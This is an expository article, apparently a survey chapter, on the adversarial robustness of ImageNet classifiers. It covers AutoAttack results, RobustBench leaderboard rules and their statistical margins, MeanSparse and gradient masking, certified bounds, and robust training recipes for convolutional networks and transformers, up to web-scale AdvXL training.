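The original AutoAttack tests included one ImageNet network under an L-infinity budget, the ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues had trained at 4/255. The table shows its accuracy on 1,000 images. It includes the untargeted DLR attack for comparison, although that attack is not part of AutoAttack.

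| Attack at 4/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| Square | 46.8% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR, 5 restarts | 32.0% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 31.0% |
| FAB, 9 targets | 28.4% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR, 9 targets | 27.7% |
| AutoAttack (all four parts) | 27.6% |

The nine-target DLR attack finds almost all the images that AutoAttack breaks, and the other three attacks together add only one more in 1,000. It also lowers accuracy 4.3 points further than the untargeted version does. In the ImageNet papers of 2018 and 2019, targeted attacks had left accuracy much higher than untargeted ones, but those attacks aimed at a single random class. AutoAttack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image and counts any error as a success.

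The choice of target classes matters a great deal when there are 999 wrong classes. Nine random picks include the highest-scoring one only 0.9% of the time. Even if an attack can reach ten wrong classes, nine random picks include at least one of them only about 9% of the time. The results of Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that similar classes tend to have high scores and to be easy to reach.

An untargeted attack also moves toward likely classes, but it follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest and can get stuck before that class overtakes the correct one. Fixing the target makes the attack try nine different classes. Some of the 4.3 points may come from extra computation, since nine targets take 900 steps and five restarts take 500.

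AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave 990 untried on ImageNet, so its upper bound on robust accuracy may be looser there. The MultiTargeted attack, which Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2019, runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn. It could in principle cover the remaining classes, but would take a lot of computation. RobustBench lists 11 CIFAR-10 models whose developers ran it alongside AutoAttack, and it lowered their scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points. Such small reductions are unsurprising on a dataset where AutoAttack already tries every wrong class, and they don't show how much MultiTargeted would lower scores on ImageNet.

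Another approach is to choose the nine targets better. A high-scoring class may still be hard to reach if small changes to the image barely affect its score. Suppose one wrong class trails by 2 points and the attacker can close only 1.5 within the budget, while another trails by 3 and the attacker can close 4. The attack can reach only the second class, but a ranking by score puts the first ahead. MALT, published by Odelia Melamed and colleagues in 2024, ranks classes by the gap in scores divided by the size of that gap's gradient, which would put the second class first.

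AutoAttack lowered earlier ImageNet robust accuracy figures by about four percentage points. The ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained at 4/255 had scored 30.2% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, and it is listed at 26.24% on *RobustBench*. The network from Engstrom and colleagues fell from 33.38% to 29.22%. Relative to the original scores, these drops are about an eighth, compared with only 6% to 8% for CIFAR-10 networks from the same two projects. This suggests that the older attacks missed more adversarial examples on ImageNet, although the perturbation budgets and test images also differ.

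### What RobustBench accepts

A standard attack is only useful if it works on the models it tests. *RobustBench* therefore excludes three kinds of defence that tend to defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust:

- Models whose gradients with respect to the image are generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values first.
- Models with a random component, which may classify the same image differently each time.
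- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering, which makes gradients very expensive or impossible to compute.

RobustBench's maintainers concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard, because they could exclude a useful defence. They preferred reliable figures to complete coverage, and promised to relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test.

A new RobustBench entry requires a public paper and a copy of the model, on which the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. For ImageNet, they use perturbations of up to 4/255 and the same 5,000 validation images for every model. They may temporarily accept scores that developers computed with AutoAttack, but mark them as unverified. The ImageNet L-infinity leaderboard had six entries in 2021, compared with 63 for CIFAR-10.

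The leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid attack. Anyone can submit an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, a possible sign of gradient masking. The CIFAR-10 network that FAB could not break led to this warning. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.40% when Square was run 30 times instead of once.

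*VanillaBench* (2026) points out that the leaderboard lacks standard models for comparison. The ImageNet table does include one, a ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean and 0% robust accuracy, but most entries have different architectures, so the table doesn't show how much clean accuracy each of them lost through adversarial training.

### How much of a difference is chance

For a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about

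$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 59.6%, close to the best ImageNet scores on the leaderboard, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±1.4 points with 5,000 images and ±3.0 points with 1,000. Testing all 50,000 validation images would reduce it to ±0.4 points but take ten times as long as testing 5,000.

The choice of images can shift a network's score. For the network from Engstrom and colleagues, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 27.6% on the 1,000 images that Croce and Hein used, and *RobustBench* gives 29.22% on its 5,000. The difference of 1.6 points is within the 2.8-point margin for the smaller sample. Clean accuracy moved the other way, from 63.4% on the smaller sample to 62.56% on the larger. A sample can therefore be slightly easy for clean accuracy but slightly hard for robust accuracy, so adjusting a robust score by the difference in clean accuracy could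 increase its error.

If two models near 59.6% had each faced their own random 5,000 images, the margin for the difference between them would be 1.9 points. Testing both on the same images usually gives a smaller margin, because many images are easy or hard for both models and don't affect the comparison. Only images on which one model is right under attack and the other is wrong matter. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and for similar models its 95% margin is about

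$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

| Images that only one model gets right | Margin on 5,000 images |
|---|---|
| 2,408 (if the models' errors were unrelated) | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 0.9 points |
| 250 | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points |

The leaderboard publishes only the totals, so computing $b$ and $c$ requires having both models and rerunning AutoAttack on each. Sometimes the totals alone are enough to rule out a firm conclusion. In May 2026, the two highest ImageNet scores in *RobustBench* were 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images. Even if the models disagreed on only eight images and the leader won seven of them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Two separately trained networks almost certainly disagree on far more than eight images, so their order could easily be due to chance.

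### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is a small addition to a network that someone has already adversarially trained. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from the idea that small variations around a feature's average value carry little information about the image but give an attacker room to work. They inserted an operator before each activation function, the non-linear step between a network's layers. For an input value $a$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set, it returns

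$$\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\mu = 0.2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, every value from −0.1 to 0.5 becomes 0.2. The weights do not change. Computing the means and standard deviations requires one pass through the training set, which took 89 minutes for a large ImageNet network.

The first version of the paper claimed records on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, adding the operator to a ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, raised its AutoAttack score from 58.48% to 59.64%. The previous best was 59.56%, from a network with a different architecture.

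The new model's claimed lead over the previous best is four images out of 5,000 (2,982 against 2,978). That difference can't be statistically significant, however much the two models' errors overlap. Even in the most favourable case, where the models disagree on only four images and the new one gets all four right, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Amini and colleagues regarded statistical uncertainty as negligible because their method involves no retraining and AutoAttack gives consistent results. This accounts for randomness in training and in the attack, but not for the choice of test images.

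The gain over the original ConvNeXt-L looks much more reliable. It is 58 images, which exceeds the margin unless the two versions disagree on more than 875 of the 5,000. Two versions of the same network with the same weights probably disagree on far fewer. But a statistical test like this relies on the attack's results, so it doesn't show whether the network became more robust or only harder for AutoAttack to break.

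There was reason to suspect the latter. Inside the blocked range the operator's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues note that this would hinder training, since most feature values lie near the mean, so they add the operator after training. The zero gradients also deprive a gradient-based attack of information. The operator's output jumps sharply at each edge of the range. In the example above, raising a value from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the output from 0.2 to 0.55, so a change of 0.1 becomes 0.35. An attacker who can find these edges may do more damage than before.

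The scores under cross-entropy Auto-PGD are consistent with this concern. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the ConvNeXt-L's clean accuracy fell from 77.96% to 76.90%, while its accuracy under attack rose from 61.48% to 62.32%. Blocking more of the signal could cause this by removing harmful features, as intended, or by hiding more of the gradient.

An adaptive attack can distinguish the two explanations. It uses the real operator to compute the model's output but a smooth substitute to compute gradients, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used in 2018 to break other defences. RobustBench reports the results on CIFAR-10 for two networks with MeanSparse. The table also includes an earlier defence that added a block based on differential equations to a robust network. Attacks computed on the underlying network succeeded against this defence.

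| Addition | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential-equation block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, first network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

In all three cases the addition appeared to make the network more robust, but a better attack reduced the modified network's score to below the original's. For the first MeanSparse network, the final gap is 213 of 10,000 test images, which is too large to be sampling error however much the two networks' errors overlap. The original networks' scores are also upper bounds, so these results don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but they do remove the evidence that it makes these networks more robust.

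The ImageNet claim also seems not to hold. *RobustBench* now lists the ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse at 58.22%, 1.4 points below the score in the first version of the paper. That is 13 fewer correctly classified images than the network gets without MeanSparse. A later Swin-L with MeanSparse scores 58.92%, compared with 59.56% for what appears to be the same network without it. Wang and colleagues describe the two MeanSparse figures as standard AutoAttack results, but the figures more likely come from an adaptive attack, because the CIFAR-10 figures for MeanSparse in the same table match the leaderboard's "best known" column.

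### Certified lower bounds

A certificate proves that a model classifies an image correctly under every permitted change, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound, and for some models the two nearly meet. RobustBench lists a small five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack can have missed at most 40 of the 10,000 test images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein tested a network with 93.32% certified accuracy against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Such comparisons are the best available check on AutoAttack because they compare it with a proof instead of another attack. However, they cover only networks trained to be easy to certify, which may also be easier than most for attacks to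 analyse.

Such training greatly reduces accuracy. The certified CIFAR-10 network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, while the best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard classifies 93.68% of them correctly and has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Many ImageNet certificates have a further limitation, because they apply to Euclidean changes. Moving all 150,528 values of an image by $\varepsilon$ gives a change with a Euclidean length of about $388\,\varepsilon$, so a certificate of Euclidean radius $r$ guarantees robustness only up to an L-infinity budget of

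$$\varepsilon = \frac{r}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx \frac{r}{388}$$

| Euclidean radius | L-infinity budget it covers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.5 | 1/255 |
| 3.0 | 2/255 |
| 6.1 | 4/255 |

A Euclidean radius of 0.5 is too small to cover a one-step change in every pixel value. The 2019 ImageNet result that Shafahi and colleagues cited, 12% certified accuracy at radius 3, also gives no guarantee at the usual L-infinity radius of 4/255. A ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues had trained for Euclidean robustness kept 28.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same Euclidean radius of 3. The two figures come from different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on one network's robust accuracy, but the gap between them is much wider than for the small certified networks.

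A model could have low certified accuracy at radius 6.1 and still withstand every change of up to 4/255. The certificate must also rule out changes that the L-infinity budget forbids, such as switching 37 values from fully off to fully on.

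## Modern architectures and longer training, 2022–2023

In 2022 the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard was 38.14% at 4/255, achieved by a double-width ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues had released in 2020. In 2023 a Swin-L reached 59.56%, which remained the record until *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) used about a billion images and beat it by 11.4 points. The networks of 2022 and 2023 used ImageNet-scale data. Their gains came from newer designs, more parameters, longer training, heavier data augmentation and better starting weights, and most studies changed several of these at once.

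### Are transformers more robust?

A convolutional network such as ResNet slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and uses a mechanism called self-attention to combine information from all of them, starting in the first layer. When vision transformers caught up with convolutional networks on ImageNet, researchers disagreed about whether transformers were also more robust.

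Some of the disagreement came from differences in perturbation size. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, point to two benchmarks that reached opposite conclusions for this reason. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, note that earlier work had found standard transformers more robust than standard convolutional networks at a perturbation size of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel step, but that this advantage is of little use at 4/255.

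Yutong Bai and colleagues argued in 2021 that convolutional networks and transformers are about equally robust if their size and training match. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, ViT-S, adversarially for 100 epochs with one attack step. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists their AutoAttack accuracies as 35.54% for the ResNet-50 and 36.56% for the ViT-S. The difference is 51 of 5,000 images and could be due to chance.

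Matched training made the transformer and the ResNet about equally accurate only under L-infinity perturbations. Under L2 perturbations of norm up to 2, which neither network had trained on, the transformer kept 41.4% accuracy and the ResNet 18.2%.

### Two recipes for transformers

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), by Edoardo Debenedetti, Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal, recommends weak augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), a perturbation budget that grows during the first epochs, and a strong penalty on large weights. Their main network was XCiT, a transformer that borrows some elements from convolutional networks. They trained it for 110 epochs with a single attack step.

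The study also used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that updates the ResNet with ideas from transformers. Among the small networks, with 22 to 29 million parameters, ViT-S reached 37.9% robust accuracy, XCiT-S12 41.8% and ConvNeXt-T 44.4%. ConvNeXt-T did best even though the training recipe was meant for transformers. The largest XCiT, with 104 million parameters, reached 47.6%.

Mo and colleagues developed their training recipe on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They found that transformers need gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient used in each weight update. Without it, ViT-B's accuracy fell to 10% on both datasets, no better than guessing. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet with standard training added about 16 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Doubling the training from 40 to 80 epochs did not help.

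Mo and colleagues then trained a Swin-B on ImageNet for 10 epochs. Swin is a transformer that processes images in stages, from fine detail to coarse, as a convolutional network does. The trained model reached 74.36% clean and 38.61% robust accuracy. They presented this as an improvement on the top robust accuracy on RobustBench, 38.14%, and as a sign of the potential of transformers. On 5,000 images, the lead in robust accuracy would be about 24 images, too few to establish a difference. The gain in clean accuracy is much clearer, at almost six points.

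### The convolutional stem

A network's stem is its first layer or layers, which turn pixels into features. A ViT has a patch stem, which cuts a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of features with a single layer. The patches don't overlap, so the stem processes neighbouring pixels separately when a patch border divides them. ConvNeXt does the same with patches of 4 × 4 pixels.

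Singh and colleagues replaced this layer with a short stack of small convolutions, a design that others had proposed to make ordinary transformer training more stable. For ViT, the stack has four layers with 3 × 3 filters. Each filter moves two positions at a time, which halves the width and height:

$$224 \to 112 \to 56 \to 28 \to 14$$

The output has the same 14 × 14 layout as before, so the rest of the network needs no change. Each position now depends on a region 31 pixels wide, and neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so the regions overlap. ConvNeXt needs only two such layers, and each output position then covers a region 7 pixels wide instead of 4. A normalisation step and an activation function follow each convolution.

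The new stem adds only 0.1% to the parameters of ConvNeXt-T and 2.9% to its computation. For ViT-S, the increases are 3.3% and 8.1%.

### Pretrained weights, augmentation and 300 epochs

Singh and colleagues also changed the training in three ways. First, they started from networks already trained normally on ImageNet-1K. Adversarial training from random weights is unstable and sometimes fails completely, and they reasoned that a low loss on clean images would help in the early stages, even though a normally trained network has no robustness. No trained versions with the new stem existed, so they took a standard network, replaced its stem with the new one, randomly initialized, and trained it normally for another 50 to 100 epochs.

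Second, they used heavy augmentation, which earlier work on robust transformers had advised against. The methods include random distortions (RandAugment), blanking out a rectangle, pasting part of one photograph into another (CutMix), and blending two photographs (MixUp). MixUp blends the labels in the same proportion as the images:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

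With $\lambda = 0.7$, an image that blends a dog photo with a cat photo gets the label "70% dog, 30% cat". Training ran for 300 epochs instead of 50 and used two steps of Auto-PGD at 4/255.

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy as each change is added to the previous ones. Isotropic ConvNeXt is an intermediate design with a ViT's layout but convolutions in place of self-attention.

| Network | Random weights, light augmentation | Pretrained weights | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
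|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Pretrained weights improved every network by 4.5 to 9.9 points. Heavy augmentation added about five points to ConvNeXt-T but almost nothing to the other two designs at 50 epochs. Those two gained more from longer training, perhaps because they needed more time to learn from the augmented images.

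The gain attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a randomly initialized ConvNeXt, training failed. The five-point gain from augmentation therefore also depended on the pretrained weights, at least in a 50-epoch run.

After 300 epochs, the convolutional stem added 4.1 points of L-infinity robust accuracy for ViT-S and 0.9 for ConvNeXt-T. It made almost no difference on larger ConvNeXts. At 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.34% with a patch stem and 54.38% with a convolutional one, a difference of two images. The convolutional stem helped much more against L2 perturbations of size 2, raising ConvNeXt-T from 38.0% to 48.4% and ViT-S from 37.5% to 50.4%. Singh and colleagues leave open why the L2 gains are larger.

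### What longer training costs

Singh and colleagues measure cost in forward and backward passes per training image. With two attack steps, each epoch takes three passes.

| ConvNeXt-T | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch stem, Debenedetti and colleagues | 110 | 1 | 220 | 44.4% |
| Patch stem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 46.5% |
| Convolutional stem | 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4% |
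| Convolutional stem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5% |
| Convolutional stem | 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.5% |
| Convolutional stem | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.2% |

The new recipe beats the older one with less compute, but the count of passes per image leaves out standard training. That is reasonable for the patch stem, since anyone can download the starting weights. The convolutional stem needed 100 extra epochs of standard training, which adds 100 passes per image and roughly doubles the compute for the shortest run. Longer training also brought small returns, with an increase from 100 passes to 1,200 gaining 3.8 points.

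Part of the advantage over the older recipe came from the training attack. When trained with two steps of ordinary PGD instead of Auto-PGD, the patch-stem network had 45.4% robust accuracy, only one point above the older result, although its clean accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

### Larger images at test time

Standard networks often become more accurate when tested on larger images than they were trained on. Singh and colleagues found that robust accuracy also rises, up to a point, even though a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. Their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained only at 224 pixels, had 75.9% clean and 56.1% robust accuracy at that resolution. These rose to 76.9% and 57.3% at 256 pixels, but robust accuracy fell to 56.6% at 320 pixels.

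Raising the resolution helps less when the perturbations are larger. At 8/255, the same network's robust accuracy was 30.4% at 224 pixels, 31.0% at 256 and 27.9% at 320, so at the largest size the harm from giving the attacker more pixels to change outweighed the gain in clean accuracy.

The same group also released a ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem. It has 77.0% clean and 57.7% robust accuracy on 224×224 images, and 78.2% and 59.4% on 320×320 images. The larger images have about twice as many pixels, so gaining the extra 1.7 points of robust accuracy requires roughly twice the computation for each prediction.

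### The recipe behind Swin-L

Liu and colleagues trained ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins against perturbations of up to 4/255, generated with three PGD steps. Their recipe for the three newer designs combines heavy augmentation with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. The recipe also calls for 300 epochs of training when a network starts from random weights. They tested its components on Swin-S, which has about 50 million parameters.

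| Added to the recipe for Swin-S | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| MixUp | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| Label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| Weight averaging | 76.6% | 55.6% |

These results come from 1,000 images. If two versions of the network disagree on 100 of them, the margin of error for the difference is about two points, so only MixUp's 5.2-point gain clearly exceeds noise. Adding a weight penalty of 0.1 to label smoothing lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7%. Singh and colleagues saw no difference between penalties of 0.005 and 0.05, but a penalty of 0.5 cut their ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 47.5% to 27.5%. Neither result supports the strong penalty in the light recipe, although the best value may depend on the network and other training settings.

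Liu and colleagues report 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy for Swin-L on their 1,000 images. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, the figures are 78.9% and 59.6%. The smaller sample seems easier, since other networks with results on both sets, including the three XCiTs, also score between one and four points higher on it. Rankings within the sample are still informative, but its percentages are too high to compare with RobustBench's.

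### Comparing the networks

All the robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack at 4/255. The stems are patch stems unless the table says otherwise.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Adversarial epochs | Starting weights | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, Bai and colleagues | 22 | 100 | Probably random | 66.6% | 36.6% |
| Swin-B, Mo and colleagues | 88 | 10 | ImageNet-1K | 74.4% | 38.6% |
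| XCiT-S12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 26 | 110 | Probably random | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, Debenedetti and colleagues | 29 | 110 | Probably random | 71.6% | 44.4% |
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 104 | 110 | Probably random | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 29 | 300 | ImageNet-1K | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 87 | 250 | ImageNet-1K | 76.3% | 54.7% |
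| ConvNeXt-B, Liu and colleagues | 89 | 300 | Probably random | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 89 | 250 | ImageNet-1K | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| Swin-B, Liu and colleagues | 88 | 300 | Random | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | About 190 | Unclear | Unclear | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| The same network at 320 pixels | About 190 | Unclear | Unclear | 78.2% | 59.4% |
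| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | About 190 | Unclear | Probably ImageNet-21K | 78.9% | 59.6% |

**Architecture.** The results in the table largely settle the original dispute for L-infinity changes. With the same training recipe and almost the same size, the transformer Swin-B classifies 17 more of 5,000 images correctly under attack than the convolutional ConvNeXt-B. Differences within each family are much larger. On their 1,000 images, Liu and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 57.3% for Swin-B and 49.7% for ViT-B, both transformers of about the same size. Whether a network is a transformer is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness after adversarial training.

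Liu and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt's robustness to features it shares with modern transformers: patches at the input, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. Their experiments compare whole networks and don't test each feature separately. Singh and colleagues found that ConvNeXt was at least as robust without its patch stem, which is evidence against attributing its robustness to the patches.

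Among Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts trained for 50 epochs with the patch stem, robust accuracy rose with model size, from 46.5% at 29 million parameters to 52.3% at 50 million and 54.3% at 89 million. But size can't explain the whole rise since 2020. The small ConvNeXt-T, trained for 300 epochs, scores more than ten points higher than the 69-million-parameter ResNet that led RobustBench in 2022.

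Swin-B's robust accuracy varied widely with how it was trained. The version from Mo and colleagues scored 38.6% after 10 epochs, a 2022 version from Alibaba's EasyRobust toolkit scored 48.1% after 90, and the version from Liu and colleagues scored 56.2% after 300. Clean accuracy rose by less than two points across the three. The recipes also differ in augmentation, optimiser and starting weights, so the 17.6-point gain in robust accuracy can't all be credited to the longer schedule. The best evidence on length alone is the ablation by Singh and colleagues, where going from 50 to 300 epochs added 2.0 to 5.7 points. Mo and colleagues had found no benefit from longer training, but on much smaller datasets and without the heaviest augmentation.

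Training and architecture also interact. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 95 epochs with most of their augmentation and a different optimiser. It scored 34.1%, while the older ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues scored 36.9% on the same images. Augmentation that greatly helps Swin and ConvNeXt may do nothing for a ResNet, in which case the recipe's benefit can't be given as a single number. Nobody in these studies trained a ResNet for 300 epochs with the full recipe, so some of the gap between old and new designs could be due to training.

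The two main studies seem to disagree about the benefit of starting from pretrained weights. Singh and colleagues gained at least 4.5 points from them, but Liu and colleagues measured 57.4% for a Swin-B that started from ImageNet-21K weights and 57.3% for one that started from random weights. Training length probably explains the difference. Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs from both starts, while Liu and colleagues' pretrained network took about 100 epochs to match the one trained from random weights for 300. Pretraining may therefore save time without raising the final accuracy much, but neither study compared both starts at both lengths.

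The type of pretraining also matters. A ViT-B that started from CLIP's image encoder reached 42.8%, compared with 49.7% for one that started from random weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that the encoder had to be rebuilt during adversarial training because it had been trained to work with a text model.

Swin-L probably started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, more than ten times as many as ImageNet-1K. Liu and colleagues don't state how they initialised the network, but they credit ImageNet-21K weights with making their larger models feasible to train, and the only standard Swin-L in their study was pretrained on that dataset. The extra images may not have raised its robust accuracy. When Singh and colleagues switched from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K weights, robust accuracy rose by 0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T at 50 epochs, but fell by 0.3 points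 at 300 epochs and by 0.4 points for ViT-B. Those networks have less than half as many parameters as Swin-L, however, and a larger network might benefit more from the extra data.

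## Training on web-scale data, 2024–2026

In the studies of 2022 and 2023, adversarial training used only ImageNet-1K, and any extra images were used only to pretrain the starting weights. Wang, Li and colleagues included the extra images in the adversarial training. Their method, AdvXL, trains networks of up to a billion parameters on as many as 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The largest network has 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for Swin-L, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a higher figure.

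### Small images and weak attacks first

The cost of one training image depends on its size and on the number of attack steps. At 112 pixels, ViT-B/16 processes 49 patches instead of the 196 at 224 pixels, and training with one attack step takes half as many passes as training with three. A 112-pixel image with a one-step attack therefore costs about an eighth as much as a 224-pixel image with a three-step attack. AdvXL does most of its training the cheap way:

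1. Pretraining uses small images, usually 112 pixels across, and one or two PGD steps. On ImageNet-1K it runs for 256 million images, or 200 epochs.
2. Fine-tuning uses 224-pixel images and three PGD steps, for 38.4 million images.
3. The two largest networks then train on another 6.4 million images at 336 pixels.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested these choices by training ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K. The table compares different ways of shrinking the pretraining images. They then fine-tuned every network in the same way on full-size images and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20.

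| Pretraining images | Relative compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 pixels, keeping one block of a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 224 pixels, keeping a random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the image works better than hiding parts of it, presumably because a smaller image still shows the whole object. Strengthening the attack during pretraining from one step to three doubled the computation, did not change PGD-20 accuracy (52.5%), and lowered clean accuracy from 73.0% to 71.8%.

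Without fine-tuning, however, the 112-pixel version had only 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20. Fine-tuning with one attack step raised this to 50.6%, and with three steps to 52.5%. So the extra training on full-size images accounted for 11.3 of the 13.2 points gained, and the stronger attack for only 1.9. The 39.3% accuracy before fine-tuning also shows that single-step pretraining had not caused catastrophic overfitting.

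### Captions instead of class labels

Most web images have no class label, only a caption. AdvXL handles this with CLIP's training loss. An image encoder turns each attacked image into a list of features $v_i$, and a text encoder turns its caption into a list $t_i$ of the same length. Both lists are scaled to length 1, so that $v_i \cdot t_j$ measures how similar image $i$ is to caption $j$. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the loss is

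$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small if the network can pick the right caption for each image, and the second if it can pick the right image for each caption. The number $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

Suppose a batch has two pairs and $\tau = 0.05$. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, the right caption gets a probability of 88%. If an attacker shifts these similarities to 0.22 and 0.26, the probability falls to 31%. The attack searches for pixel changes that lower this probability, and the trainer then adjusts the image encoder to raise it again.

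Training updates only the image encoder. The text encoder comes from an earlier CLIP-style model and stays frozen, which saves computation and makes the caption features fixed targets, much like class labels in ordinary training. The text encoder's size hardly matters, since the same image network reached between 62.2% and 62.3% accuracy under PGD-20 with text encoders of three different sizes.

The download page from Wang, Li and colleagues lists ImageNet-1K alongside the captioned web data for both of AdvXL's largest networks, so AdvXL's ImageNet results are not zero-shot. The later training stages probably use ImageNet-1K, because their lengths of 38.4 million and 6.4 million images equal 30 and five passes through it.

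### Model size, data and schedule

The next table gives AdvXL's main scaling runs. This version of ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images, LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. Compute is in units of $10^{19}$ operations. The robust accuracies are again measured with PGD-20, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so they can't be compared with RobustBench leaderboard scores.

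| Network | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Pretraining images | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
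| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
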